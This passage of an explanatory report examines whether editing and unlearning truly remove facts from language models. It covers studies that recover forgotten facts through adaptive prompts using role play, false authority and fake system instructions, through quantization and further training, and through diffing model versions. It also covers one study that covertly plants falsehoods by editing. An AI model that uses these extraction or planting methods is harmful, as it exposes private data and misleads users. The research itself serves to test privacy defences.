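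The other reason for caution is the edits themselves. All of them came from CounterFact, where researchers replace a true fact with a false one, such as changing an American football quarterback into a midfielder. The training data probably mentioned the true fact many times and in many forms, so much of it may remain in the model for a trained input to recover. A developer who corrects a mistake replaces a false claim with a true one. If the model made up Varnholt's conviction from scraps about bookkeepers and court reports, it may contain much less that supports the false claim, and an edit might suppress the claim more thoroughly. The claim could also be harder to remove, because the same general patterns that produced it could produce it again. Nobody has run the experiment on verified mistakes of that kind, so we can't tell from the 80% which is right.

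The result applies more directly to someone who wants a true fact hidden. Suppose the chatbot had correctly learned Varnholt's home address from several websites, and the developer edited in a false one to protect her. The researchers did something very similar with the footballers, and the original fact came back four times out of five.

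## Experiments on removed facts

Unlearning should suit a person who wants a true fact removed, such as a home address, better than an edit that replaces it with a false one. Several unlearning methods do very well on ordinary questions. But researchers in two 2026 studies also used strategic prompts, worded to draw out what a model withholds, and recovered removed facts in 8% to 84% of cases, depending on the method. Some of that spread is probably because the researchers differed widely in how strictly they defined recovery.

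### Two hundred invented authors

Both studies used TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. Researchers themselves teach the model the facts about these authors, so they can list everything its training data contained about each one, which nobody can do for a real person.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model with three billion parameters, on all 4,000 questions and answers. They then applied six unlearning methods to copies of the trained model, with forget sets covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors (2, 10 and 20 people).

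Two of the methods don't change the model's parameters. In-context unlearning (ICUL) puts worked examples before the question, including one that gives a wrong answer to that same question. SPUL trains a short input that steers the model away from the forgotten material. Similar trained inputs can bring edited models back to their old answers. The other four methods change the parameters. They are NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards a plausible alternative answer; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal activity when it processes the material to forget.

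### What a forget quality of 0.92 means

The test for forget quality uses a "truth ratio" for each question, which compares the probability that a model gives to several wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right one. The 40 questions about two authors produce 40 ratios for the unlearned model and 40 for the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two distributions, and its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models behaved alike.

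A score of 0.92 therefore means that the test found almost no evidence of a difference, not that the model has forgotten 92% of the facts. The test also uses only the probabilities of answers that the researchers supply, not the text that the model writes.

A difference is harder to detect with few questions. With 40 ratios from each model, the largest gap must reach about 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 400 ratios from each, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. This may partly explain why SPUL's forget quality fell from 0.266 with two forgotten authors to 0.001 with twenty. Its average truth ratio on the forgotten questions hardly changed (0.717 with two authors and 0.723 with twenty), so SPUL may have been about equally poor throughout, with only the larger tests able to detect it. Gupta and colleagues instead conclude that the prompt-based methods degrade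 as the forget set grows.

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO did much better. Their forget quality was between 0.919 and 0.999 at all three sizes, while RMU's was between 0.466 and 0.765. All four kept a model utility of about 0.5, compared with 0.23 for SPUL. This is an impressive result at the largest size, where 400 questions make a difference fairly easy to detect. By the usual standard, a developer could have reported that these models had forgotten the authors they were meant to forget.

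### The same models under strategic prompts

The strategic prompts took much more computation than the standard tests, so the team used them only on the smallest forget set, which had two authors and 40 questions. They left out SPUL and ICUL, which had done badly on the larger sets. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, reworded each question in eight general ways, including role play, claims of special authority, hypothetical cases, multiple choice and text completion. When an attempt failed, Llama reworded it and tried again. A third model, trained on TOFU by the researchers, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

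| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery rate | Least successful kind of prompt | Most successful kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

Unlearning lowered the recovery rate by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. Forget quality was a poor guide to leakage, since SimNPO had a nearly perfect score and still leaked removed information in three quarters of the responses. Claims of special authority and false system instructions were the most effective ways to recover the facts overall, while multiple choice was the least effective for all four methods. Gu and colleagues found the reverse with edited facts, where offering the model both answers made many corrections fail.

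### What counted as a leak

The recovery rates depend heavily on the scoring model. To check it, one member of Gupta and colleagues' team reviewed ten hand-picked responses without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. The three errors were two false alarms and one missed leak. Ten responses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the team doesn't claim otherwise.

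The false alarms still show how the scoring can go wrong. In TOFU, one of the invented authors has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. The model unlearned with SimNPO gave their jobs as architect and journalist, and the scoring model gave this answer 0.739, far above the threshold. The wrong answer is the same sentence with different jobs, so it contains 11 of the right answer's 14 words in the same order. Across all 1,280 responses, the scores closely tracked a simple measure of word overlap (correlation 0.924). NPO and similar methods often produce answers of this kind, which word overlap wrongly flags as leaks.

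The 0.2 threshold is also very close to the scores of some plainly wrong answers. In reply to two questions, the model unlearned with RMU described another author, Nikolai Abilov, as a writer on computer programming. One answer scored 0.189 and the other 0.213, so only one counted as a leak.

Some questions also contain clues to their answers. As an example of recovery, Gupta and colleagues show that a strategic prompt got the SimNPO model to name Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, exactly as in the forgotten text. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never come across him would probably make the same guess. Another question in the check asks for the gender of an author called Basil, which the name itself suggests.

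The team did not report how often a model that had never learned about the two authors would pass the same test, which would be the obvious control, although it needed such a model to calculate forget quality. In Hossain and Kagal's experiments on TOFU, answers from a model never trained on the forgotten authors had an average overlap of 0.408 with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. This can't be converted into a recovery rate because the scoring model doesn't measure overlap directly, but a never-trained model would very likely have passed the 0.2 threshold on some questions.

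The share of real recall that NPO removed depends on the missing figure, the never-trained model's score. If that model had scored 50%, then 37.5 points of the original 87.5% would have been real recall, and NPO's drop of 14.7 points would have removed about two fifths of it. If the never-trained model had scored 10%, NPO would have removed only about a fifth.

Guessing and lenient scoring are unlikely to explain everything, though. In the check, the model unlearned with AltPO named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award. The one unlearned with NPO reproduced a whole sentence, word for word, about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped Abilov's style. In neither case did the prompt contain the answer. Also, if easy questions caused most of the leaks, the same questions should have leaked from all four models, but the correlations between the models'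 scores were weak, at most 0.29. (Noise in the scoring would weaken them too.)

It's unclear whether the strategic wording caused the leaks. One of the eight kinds of prompt was close to a plain request for the facts, and it recovered them in 77.5% to 82.5% of responses. The team doesn't report how the scoring model rated answers to the original English questions, so some of these facts might have come out without any special wording. Forget quality would not have revealed this because it isn't based on written answers.

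### The same questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They checked the wording by translating the questions back, and dropped one Japanese question. The four unlearned models gave the forgotten fact in 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%. The rate was highest in German, at 10%, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

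This is only weak evidence that people can't get around unlearning by switching languages. The researchers used a different measure here, counting an answer as a leak when its word overlap with the right answer was above 0.3. An answer in Arabic script shares no words with an English one even if it reveals the fact, and the leaks were concentrated in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The researchers also report no results in these languages for the model before unlearning. The model had learned about the authors in English and may never have been able to discuss them in Hindi.

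The translated questions were plain, so their results differ from the 72.8% to 84.3% figures in language, wording and scoring. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the two sets of figures as equivalent. Lizzo and Heck list unlearning across languages as an open problem, and these results don't settle it.

### One success in thousands of attempts

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) compare plain and strategic questions. The later study that adapted their method lacks this comparison. They unlearned 20 of TOFU's fictional authors from a model with about one billion parameters, and used the same scoring model for both kinds of question. The scoring was also stricter about what counted as a leak, excluding responses that scored about 0.8 and contained traces of the right answer.

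Plain questions recovered 0% to 4.75% of the 400 facts, depending on the unlearning method. For the strategic prompts, an attacking model wrote many versions of each question. After each round it kept the most promising ones and reworked them, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. This recovered 8.25% to 60% of the facts. To check how much the rewording helped, the researchers also generated 1,000 answers to each question without improving the prompt. The table shows the four methods that appear in both studies.

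| Method | Plain question | 1,000 answers, wording not improved | Strategic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, was the most resistant of the seven methods. It leaked 8.25% under strategic prompts. Two methods that train the model to answer that it doesn't know leaked 22% each.

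These percentages are the shares of facts that at least one prompt recovered. They show what a patient attacker with plenty of computing power could get at least once, but not how often a typical attempt works. A privacy regulator would want to know both. Someone who recovers Ilse Varnholt's address on the four-thousandth attempt still has her address, but the EDPB's test depends on which means people are reasonably likely to use.

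The attacker also had the hidden answer, which most strangers wouldn't, while it reworded the question. This helped it judge when it was getting close, but meant that a prompt might hint at the answer. The main results again lack a model that never learned about the authors. Even so, the rise from at most 4.75% to as much as 60% is the more convincing evidence that unlearned models suppress facts they can still produce, because the questions, the model and the scoring stayed the same.

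The two studies rank the methods very differently. RMU was the weakest of the four in Gupta and colleagues' tests and the strongest in Rybak and colleagues'. SimNPO and NPO performed almost equally in the first study, but SimNPO leaked far more than NPO in the second, even though the two had scored about equally on standard measures of forgetting. A company that relied on either table to choose an unlearning method might therefore choose a poor one.

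### Editing used as unlearning

A company could also remove a fact by editing the model to give an answer that doesn't reveal it. In Hossain and Kagal's tests on TOFU, only two of nine combinations of editing method and replacement answer passed the forget quality threshold: ROME with the word "dummy" and in-context editing with wrong answers. Using ROME to insert wrong answers or evasive replies damaged the model so badly that it didn't answer many questions.

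WISE, by contrast, kept model utility at about 0.61, almost the same as the reference model's, but only because its edits didn't take effect when the model wrote its own answers. Those answers still overlapped almost completely with the text it was supposed to forget. Neither of the two combinations that passed was tested against strategic prompts. Hossain and Kagal mention 2023 work in which other researchers deleted facts with ROME and MEMIT, then recovered them from the models' internal activity and by rephrasing the question.

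*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) tests editing as a way to remove everything a model knows about a real person. Its main benchmark, RWKU, contains 100 well-known people, such as the actor Jackie Chan, whom the models had learned about during their original training. Each test targets one person and starts from a fresh copy of the model.

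Editing methods normally treat each fact separately. The changes needed for "Jackie Chan was born in Hong Kong" and "Jackie Chan starred in Rush Hour" may then conflict, and some facts remain in the model. Han and colleagues' method, CAE, collects facts about a person from Wikidata, rephrases them, and computes a change for each that makes the model answer that the fact is unknown, with a penalty that keeps the changes similar. CAE then writes the changes into several layers with a formula like MEMIT's. About twenty examples per person were enough.

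The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the 100 people. Scores in the first two columns should fall after unlearning, and those in the last, which covers closely related facts, should stay high.

| Method | Plain questions | Strategic prompts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| CAE | 7.4 | 22.0 | 72.2 |
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 31.4 | 76.4 |
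| AlphaEdit | 52.6 | 58.9 | 84.1 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

This result is more encouraging for unlearning than those on TOFU. Strategic prompts still extracted roughly three times as much from the CAE models as plain questions did, but far less than they had before unlearning. NPO, which barely reduced leaks in Gupta and colleagues' study, cut the score under strategic prompts by about two thirds. One likely reason is that the benchmark's strategic prompts are fixed in advance, whereas both TOFU studies reworded failed attempts.

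However, the side effects are serious. CAE lowered the models' scores on facts related to the person by about a fifth, and in-context unlearning lowered them by well over a third. A company that removed facts about a politician this way might also damage its chatbot's answers about the politician's party and colleagues. AlphaEdit, which did best among the editing methods Gu and colleagues compared, protected related facts but left most of the person's details in place.

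CAE also did worse when a question didn't name the person. This matters for someone like Varnholt, whom people may know as the bookkeeper on the high street. Han and colleagues report that when they removed facts about one person after another from the same model, the earlier removals remained effective, but they tested this with only five people.

### A method built to resist

Some researchers reply that these weaknesses come from particular methods, not from unlearning itself. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid the usual failures. The method makes the model uncertain about each word of the text to be forgotten, stopping at 70% of the maximum possible uncertainty. Before each forgetting step, it trains the model on the retain set to repair the knowledge it should keep.

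When BLADE was used to remove facts about two authors from a one-billion-parameter model, it cut the average probability of the right answers to 0.002. The model's utility was 0.599, almost the same as that of a model that had never learned about the two authors (0.597). Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then tried rephrased questions, two fixed strategic wordings, tests for traces of the training data, and strings of characters chosen by a search algorithm to provoke an answer. BLADE resisted all four. It had the lowest leak rate under the strategic wordings at every size of forget set, though a rival method was about as good in some of the other tests.

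Two fixed wordings are a much easier test than the thousands of adaptive prompts in *REBEL*. A response also counted as a leak only if, roughly, more than half of it matched the right answer. BLADE may well survive harder tests, but nobody has yet reported running them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that the protection weakens when an attacker can train the model again on the forgotten data.

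If unlearning means behaving like a model that never saw the data, BLADE also forgets too much. The never-trained model assigned the right answers an average probability of 0.166, and its answers overlapped with them by 0.414. BLADE's figures were 0.002 and 0.038. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues regard this as clean forgetting, because the rest of the model still works. That view is reasonable for a person who wants her address kept secret, but, as with edits, the model's unusual uncertainty about her could reveal that she had asked for a removal.

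BLADE puts its changes in a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because a developer can undo a mistake by switching the add-on off. However, the forgotten facts also remain intact unless the developer merges the add-on into the model and deletes the original.

Comparisons between methods also depend on how well the researchers tuned each one. SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.999 in Gupta and colleagues' study but hardly worked in the BLADE paper, where the right answers still had an average probability of 0.858 after unlearning. The models differ in size, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in settings cause large swings in unlearning results, and that good settings for one model or dataset often fail on another.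 Training loss was also a poor guide, because it kept moving in one direction while the unlearned model first improved and then got worse. A method's poor score in one study is therefore weak evidence against it, and a good score on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Whether invented authors are a fair test

Another objection is that TOFU's fictional authors are too artificial. A model learns about them through brief extra training on one set of questions and answers, while it learns about real people over a long training run from many kinds of text. Gupta and colleagues accept that they would need to run tests with real personal information before generalising.

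The objection doesn't clearly favour unlearning, though. A study listed by MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, suggests that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is for facts from the original training. Facts that appear in many sources may be harder to remove completely. If so, recovery rates would be higher for real facts than on TOFU.

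But TOFU's facts are also unusually well learned. Before unlearning, the model in Han and colleagues' experiments gave the right answers an average probability of 0.99 and reproduced them almost word for word. Chatbots have learned facts about few private people this well, and weakly learned facts might be easier to remove. Han and colleagues' results on famous people don't resolve this, because the models had also learned a great deal about them.

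Real documents raise a different difficulty because the text to forget can closely resemble the text to keep. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE on the Harry Potter books and on 889 BBC news articles, using a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. BLADE did very well on the books. The model could no longer reproduce passages, and it kept most of its other knowledge. It scored 0.089 on questions about the removed text, compared with 0.303 for a model never trained on that text.

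On the news articles, BLADE's model still scored 0.545 on questions about the removed text, against 0.324 for a model never trained on that text. Ordinary questions, without strategic prompts, brought out much of what the model should have lost. GradDiff, an older method, scored 0.329 on the removed text, but only 0.269 on the articles it was meant to keep, about half the never-trained model's 0.552. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that the removed and kept articles are too alike to separate cleanly. On their measure of shared vocabulary, the two news sets scored 0.957 out of 1, while TOFU's forgotten and retained authors scored between 0.17 and 0.45.

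A newspaper that asks a developer to remove its articles is in much the same position as the BBC in this test, because other newspapers will have covered the same events. Varnholt's address may be in the same position if it appears in a directory with her neighbours' addresses, which the developer has no reason to remove.

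## What happens to a change after the model is released

In most experiments on edited and unlearned models, researchers test the same model they changed. Customers often use a different version, which the company may have compressed to make it cheaper to run or another company may have trained further on its own data. Anyone who kept the earlier version can also compare it with the changed one. In these ways, a removed fact can come back or the removal can become visible, even if no one thinks of a clever question.

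### Rounding a small change away

Developers usually store parameters as 16-bit numbers, and quantization often rounds them to 8 or 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. In the simplest scheme, the software goes through the parameters in blocks and replaces each parameter w with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

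where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest parameter in the block. Δ is the step between one allowed value and the next.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a block whose largest parameter is 200. (Real parameters are mostly far smaller, but the proportions are the same.) The step between values is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a parameter from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 in the 4-bit version, so the change disappears. In the 8-bit version they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains. A change of 3 moves only about one parameter in eight to the next 4-bit value, because the parameter must already lie near a rounding boundary.

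Developers keep the changes from unlearning small to protect the rest of the model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. MUSE, a benchmark built on the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, uses a rate of at most 0.00001 for unlearning, while Meta used 0.0003 to train Llama 3 8B. Training on the retain set also keeps the parameters close to where they started. After 4-bit rounding, most parameters may have the same values they would have had without unlearning.

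Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE with gradient ascent and NPO. When these methods included training on the retain set, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The percentages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision. One unlearned model's score for reproducing Harry Potter passages rose from 13.0 to 75.6 after rounding, while the original's fell from 99.8 to 85.3. The unlearned model's score therefore rose from 13% of the original's to 89%.

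Two years later, researchers had found ways to reduce the problem but had not eliminated it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, calculate that 4-bit rounding raises the retained share on the news articles from about 13% to about 54%. The table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' for one method, NPO with a retain term, on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

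| Model | Rounding | Removed articles | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 bits | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never trained on the removed articles | 4 bits | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned with NPO | None | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 8 bits | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 4 bits | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| NPO with Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 4 bits | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| NPO with Wang and colleagues' remedy | 4 bits | 29.3 | 31.6 |

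Rounding the model to 4 bits brought back the removed articles and also repaired the damage that unlearning had done to its memory of the articles it was meant to keep. Its scores on both sets of articles were almost the same as the compressed original model's, which is good evidence that rounding had cancelled most of the change. Two other 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave much the same result.

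Rounding to 8 bits did little harm here. But R1 1776 went back to refusing questions at 8 bits, so a company can't assume that 8-bit compression is safe.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate only in the parts of the model that matter most for the material to be forgotten. The model still showed little of the removed knowledge after rounding. However, the method was very sensitive to how it was configured, and with one combination of settings the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

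Wang and colleagues imitate the rounding during unlearning, so that the unlearning has to work with rounded values. They round only the parameters that affect forgetting much more than they affect retained knowledge, about 0.1% of the total, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In the table, this remedy and SURE both keep the score on the removed articles below that of a model never trained on them, but the model loses about a third of the knowledge it was meant to keep. NPO had already caused most of that loss before compression. With a different unlearning method and the two more sophisticated kinds of rounding, Wang and colleagues' remedy cut the score on the removed articles from about 50 to 37 or 38. The model had scored 27.1 before compression, so some of the knowledge still came back.

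Other researchers make the change larger by concentrating it. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on (LoRA), which they merge into the model before rounding. With gradient ascent and a retain term, the LoRA version scored zero on questions about the Harry Potter books both before and after 4-bit rounding. On the news articles, the same method scored 60.1 before rounding, against 63.7 for the original model. It had forgotten hardly anything that rounding could restore, so it could pass a compression test without having worked. Most of the versions without LoRA had the same problem.

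Removal with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* also mostly survived rounding. After 4-bit rounding, the model's score on the removed news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below that of a model never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after 8-bit or 4-bit rounding, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In all these cases, the inventors were testing their own method.

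A developer can also check the parameters directly. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts how many of the changed parameters moved by at least half a rounding step, and finds more of them when unlearning concentrates on selected layers than when it spreads small changes across the model. A developer could treat a low count as a warning before testing the model's answers. If the developer runs the model itself, it can repeat its removal tests on the compressed version, but it has no such control over a model that other people download and compress.

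### Training that has nothing to do with the removed fact

Companies often train a model a little further on their own documents or examples of customer questions. When harmless training like this brings back a removed fact, researchers call it benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model forget a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then trained it on computer-written descriptions of the characters, with facts such as Harry's date of birth. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

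*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for the recovery of removed material, found that further training brought back more of it when the training text overlapped more with what had been removed. But Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of training text differed in size, so the models trained on larger sets had also gone through more steps. When they allowed the same number of steps for each set and compared the best scores, most of the difference disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") brought back about as much removed material as text about Harry Potter did.

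Researchers suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic, and tested this on the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget ten of these authors. They then gave the model an author's place and date of birth, asked for the full name, and counted only exact answers as recoveries.

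One group of models received further training on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another group trained on questions in the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in Taipei...?"), but about authors the model was supposed to remember. The second set of questions shared more wording with the test questions, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the first.

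Further training on the second set consistently brought back more names than training on the first. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, however long the further training lasted, while the second restored forgotten names after a few steps. With SCRUB, the second set restored the forgotten names completely. Only the first set contained the forgotten names, but its questions started from the name, while the test asked the model to produce the name. Edits are one-directional in the same way.

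Yoon and colleagues explain the result by noting that unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is", which recurs in many answers, and the names much less. Further training on similar questions restored the phrase, and the names returned too. This explanation fits the TOFU results well but the filler text results less convincingly, since all the Harry Potter training sets scored similarly for shared wording (0.177 to 0.189). Perhaps almost any further training disturbs a weak suppression.

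The explanation also led to a remedy. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set in many different forms before the unlearning began. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, further training no longer brought the names back. Unlearning on paraphrases also did less damage to the rest of the model, which scored an average of 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing. Both scores are too low for this version of gradient ascent to be fit for a product.

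If the model had learned an accusation against Ilse Varnholt from sentences of the form "Ilse Varnholt is a bookkeeper who...", a firm could conceivably bring it back after its removal by training the model on profiles of its own staff. A developer that lets customers train its model can look for requests that mention her, but Yoon and colleagues point out that it would have much more trouble spotting harmless text that has the same form as the removed sentences. They also found that LoRA, the cheapest way to train a model further, brought the names back faster than training all the parameters, which makes it riskier.

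Some of the facts that return might be newly learned or well guessed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) checks for this by giving the same further training to a model that never had the removed facts and comparing the two models. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, a simpler kind of model that represents linked facts as lists of numbers. The problem is smaller for Yoon and colleagues' main test, since a model is unlikely to guess an author's exact full name from a birthday.

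*When Forgotten Facts Return* also describes a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which training on some of the removed facts brought back others that were not in the new training data. A developer could cause this by accident. If it removes 50 people's addresses from a model and later trains the model on a web page that lists five of them, the other 45 may become easier to recover.

### Comparing the model before and after

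Removing a fact leaves two versions of a model, one with the fact and one without. Someone with access to both can ask them the same questions and look for answers that differ. If the old version gives Varnholt's address and the new one doesn't, the comparison reveals the address and suggests that she asked for its removal.

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the rights to correction and erasure apply to AI models, cites experiments in which comparing versions of a model from before and after a deletion made it easier to tell whether someone's data had been in the training set. In other experiments, researchers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence, though from much simpler models than a chatbot's. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this and may even make the comparison clearer, because if two versions differ only in one person's data,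 any difference between them points to that person.

Edits are particularly exposed to anyone who can compare a model's parameters before and after the change. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed 10, 50 or 100 facts at a time in three models with six to eight billion parameters, then tried to identify those facts from that comparison. ROME computes its change partly from the subject's key, so the change carries a mathematical trace of the subject's name. MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave a similar trace for each fact, so the number of edited facts is also visible in the change.

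Given a list of possible names, the comparison picked out between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. To find what had changed about each one, Sun and colleagues looked for the question whose answer had become much more certain after the edit, then put that question to the old model. With 100 MEMIT edits from the CounterFact collection, their first guess at the original answer was right about a third of the time, and the answer was among their first 20 guesses in 74% to 81% of cases. On a second collection, ZsRE, it was among the first 20 in 42% to 65% of cases.

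The comparison worked less well without access to the parameters. Using only the probabilities that the two versions gave to possible answers, Sun and colleagues found 70% to 98% of the subjects when there were 10 edits, and 43% to 69% on the two newer models when there were 100. An ordinary chatbot user, who sees only text, would probably find fewer.

The stronger test required both sets of parameters, knowledge of the editing method, and lists that included the right names and questions. These conditions are hard to meet with a hosted chatbot, but not with a model that anyone can download, because old versions often stay online. Needing a list of names also offers little protection if the person looking is Varnholt's neighbour and already has a name in mind.

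Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, which mixes traces of unrelated real subjects, or decoys, into the change. With 100 edits, a perfect ranking from the comparison would put the true subjects in the first 100 places, for an average place of 50.5. The average was 50.8 without the defence and 394 with a fairly strong version of it, and the MEMIT edits still worked about as well as before. At the highest strength they tested, AlphaEdit's success rate fell below half. The defence also made the models less accurate about the decoys, so if the decoys were people, a company protecting Varnholt this way would be letting its model make more mistakes about them.

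The same comparison could help a regulator. A company that claims to have corrected 40 entries could hand over both versions, and the regulator could check whether the changes concern only those 40 people.

A company might make comparison harder by releasing many changes together and withdrawing the old version. That only works if nobody has a copy.

### Copies whose makers never hear of the request

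Companies seldom build a chatbot alone. One developer trains a model, another company adapts it, a third runs it on its servers and a fourth puts it into a product. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that each participant usually knows only those it deals with directly. They call versions derived from a model "models in the dark" when there is too little transparency for anyone to trace them. If the original model contains a person's data, any of these versions may contain it too.

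A company's duties regarding copies of a model depend on how it distributes the model. If it only runs the model as a service, it can make the change in one place. If it supplies the model to particular customers, it generally has to notify them under Article 19 of the GDPR and, in CNIL's view, send them the new version. If it has published the model for anyone to download, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request. Graßhoff and colleagues note that the GDPR has no comparable duty for corrections.

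Suppose a recruitment agency uses an assistant that generates the false statement about Varnholt's fraud conviction. The agency tells her that a software firm supplied the model, so she asks the firm to correct it. The firm had downloaded the model from a developer, trained it on job adverts and supplied it to 40 agencies. One of them, a national chain, trained it again on its own records and passed the retrained model to its branches.

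The firm first has to find out where the accusation comes from. It can ask the model it originally downloaded the same questions. If that model also produces the accusation, the developer is the source. If not, the firm's own training is probably responsible, although the accusation may already have been in the downloaded model and become easier to bring out.

Next, the firm unlearns the accusation in its own model and tests the compressed version that its customers use. It informs the 40 agencies and sends them the new version. To explain the change, it may have to tell them Varnholt's name and the alleged fraud, even though some of them may never have asked the model about her. The agencies also now have both versions and could compare them.

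Most of the agencies can replace the old model with the corrected one. The national chain would lose the further training it gave its copy, so it has to repeat that training on the corrected model. Doing so may bring the accusation back. The firm doesn't know which branches have the chain's version, so it depends on the chain to pass the correction on. If the chain does nothing, a recruiter in one of its branches may still read that Varnholt is a convicted fraudster.

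The firm notifies only the companies it supplied. Article 19 does not require it to inform the developer, so other firms can keep downloading the model with the accusation in it. The firm itself may bring the accusation back when it moves to the developer's next model, unless it has kept a record of the request and tests for the accusation again. If Varnholt finds out who the developer is, she can write to it too. She would be better off asking for erasure as well as correction, because the developer has published its model and only an erasure request triggers the duty under Article 17(2).

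Even a willing developer would struggle to get a correction to everyone who has a copy of the model. Meta's Llama models have had more than a billion downloads. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could have an update mechanism, like ordinary software. But a model file can be many gigabytes, nobody can force people to install an update, and an update would not correct versions that others have already trained further.

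The lack of records also helps anyone who wants to plant a false fact and pass the model on as an ordinary copy. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted falsehoods in five models using three editing methods. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer to 90% of questions about everyday falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and to 52% of questions about specialist ones. A single planted falsehood barely affected the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a buyer who relied on such tests would be unlikely to notice. Baser and colleagues could often tell that a fact had been edited, but only after asking about it. Sun and colleagues' comparison would require the original model and a list that included the right name. If someone planted the fraud conviction on purpose, a buyer would probably find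 it only by asking about Varnholt.

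## What a recoverable fact means for each application

A company that finds an old fact still appears in 3% of its model's answers has to decide how much that matters. Those answers could give a stranger someone's home address, or send a few customers to a shop that has closed. How much it matters depends on who gets hurt, whether anyone has a reason to keep asking, and whether they can access the model's parameters or only a chat window.

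### One question or forty

Suppose a chatbot has a 3% chance of producing Ilse Varnholt's real address each time someone asks for it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where p is the chance per attempt. For 40 attempts that is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 0.70. A former client with a grudge could make 40 attempts in a lunch break, and would reach even odds on the 23rd.

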